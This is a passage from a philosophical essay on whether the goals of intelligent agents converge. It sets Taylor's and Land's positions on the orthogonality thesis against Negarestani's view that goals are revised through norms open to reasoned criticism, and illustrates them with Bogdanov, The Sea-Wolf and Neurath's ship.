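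A commenter objected that the axioms are only a minimum, so although they don't rule out a paperclip maximiser, something else about rational agents might. Taylor agreed that some things were unknown, such as how the distant parts of such a machine would coordinate, but thought that anyone who makes a claim as strong as full convergence has to justify it. That is reasonable, and Land hasn't justified the claim.

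Taylor guesses that the angle is about 3 degrees from the diagonal, which would put the thesis very close to Land's position. A commenter suggested 60 degrees. Taylor admitted that it wasn't clear what the angle was meant to measure, so neither number is strong evidence. Taylor also expects a paperclip maximiser and an AI with humane values to agree on what to do for the first million years or so, since both would collect energy and build computers, but they would be agreeing only about means.

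### Negarestani and the standards for revising a goal

Negarestani agrees with Land that an intelligence shouldn't treat its present goals as sacred. In his Triple Ampersand essay, he describes "the inhuman" as a power of revision inside human beings that lets them correct their errors and even change their standards for success. He compares our idea of the human to a portrait drawn in sand, which a wave washes away so that people can draw it again. He argues that humanists, who worship the portrait, and anti-humanists, who deface it, both treat it as finished.

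Negarestani and Land disagree about what makes one revision better than another. Negarestani holds that reasoning is governed by norms that people can state, criticise and correct, and that a new value is an improvement only if someone can give reasons for it that survive other people's objections. He accuses Land of assuming that whatever survives deserved to survive. "Land wants the wave as verdict", he writes, whereas he wants a change that people can afterwards reconstruct and understand.

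If Gandhi took Land's pill and could then explain, step by step, what had been wrong with his old values, Negarestani could accept the new ones. But if Gandhi could say only that he was now much cleverer and would defeat anyone who disagreed, he would have given no reason for his new values.

Negarestani also argues that winning is a poor test because it depends on the contest. He draws on Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who developed a general theory of organisation. Bogdanov held that selection depends on the surroundings, which people can remake. A duel selects good swordsmen and an examination selects people who know the subject, so a win alone doesn't show who is better. Negarestani uses Jack London's novel *The Sea-Wolf* as another example, in which judging by success gives thought no special value. Its captain, Wolf Larsen, lectures about the survival of the strong, while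 his brother, Death Larsen, can barely read and gets what he wants through bribery and cruelty, without a philosophy.

Land could respond that public argument is also a contest, and that powerful people bend its rules. Negarestani accepts that people can abuse norms, but thinks they can do so only because the norms exist. A forged proof deceives people because they know what a real one is supposed to do. He also accepts that hunting and being hunted probably helped shape animal minds, but denies that we can learn from this history what counts as good reasoning.

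Negarestani explains how an intelligence could improve its goals without any guarantee that they would stay fixed, but his account leaves open where the revisions would end. People need standards to judge a revision, and they can revise those standards only by relying on other standards. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared this to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the rest. Two crews who began with different ships could replace every rotten plank and still have different ships. If goals are like this, open criticism could improve them without making them converge, which would fit Taylor's view better than Land's.

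It is also unclear why a paperclip maximiser would take part. It might be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence, yet have no interest in whether anyone can justify paperclips. Negarestani could say that it wasn't truly intelligent, because true intelligence requires being able to answer for one's goals. But to rule the machine out, he would have to show that nobody could build something so good at planning unless it also cared about giving reasons.
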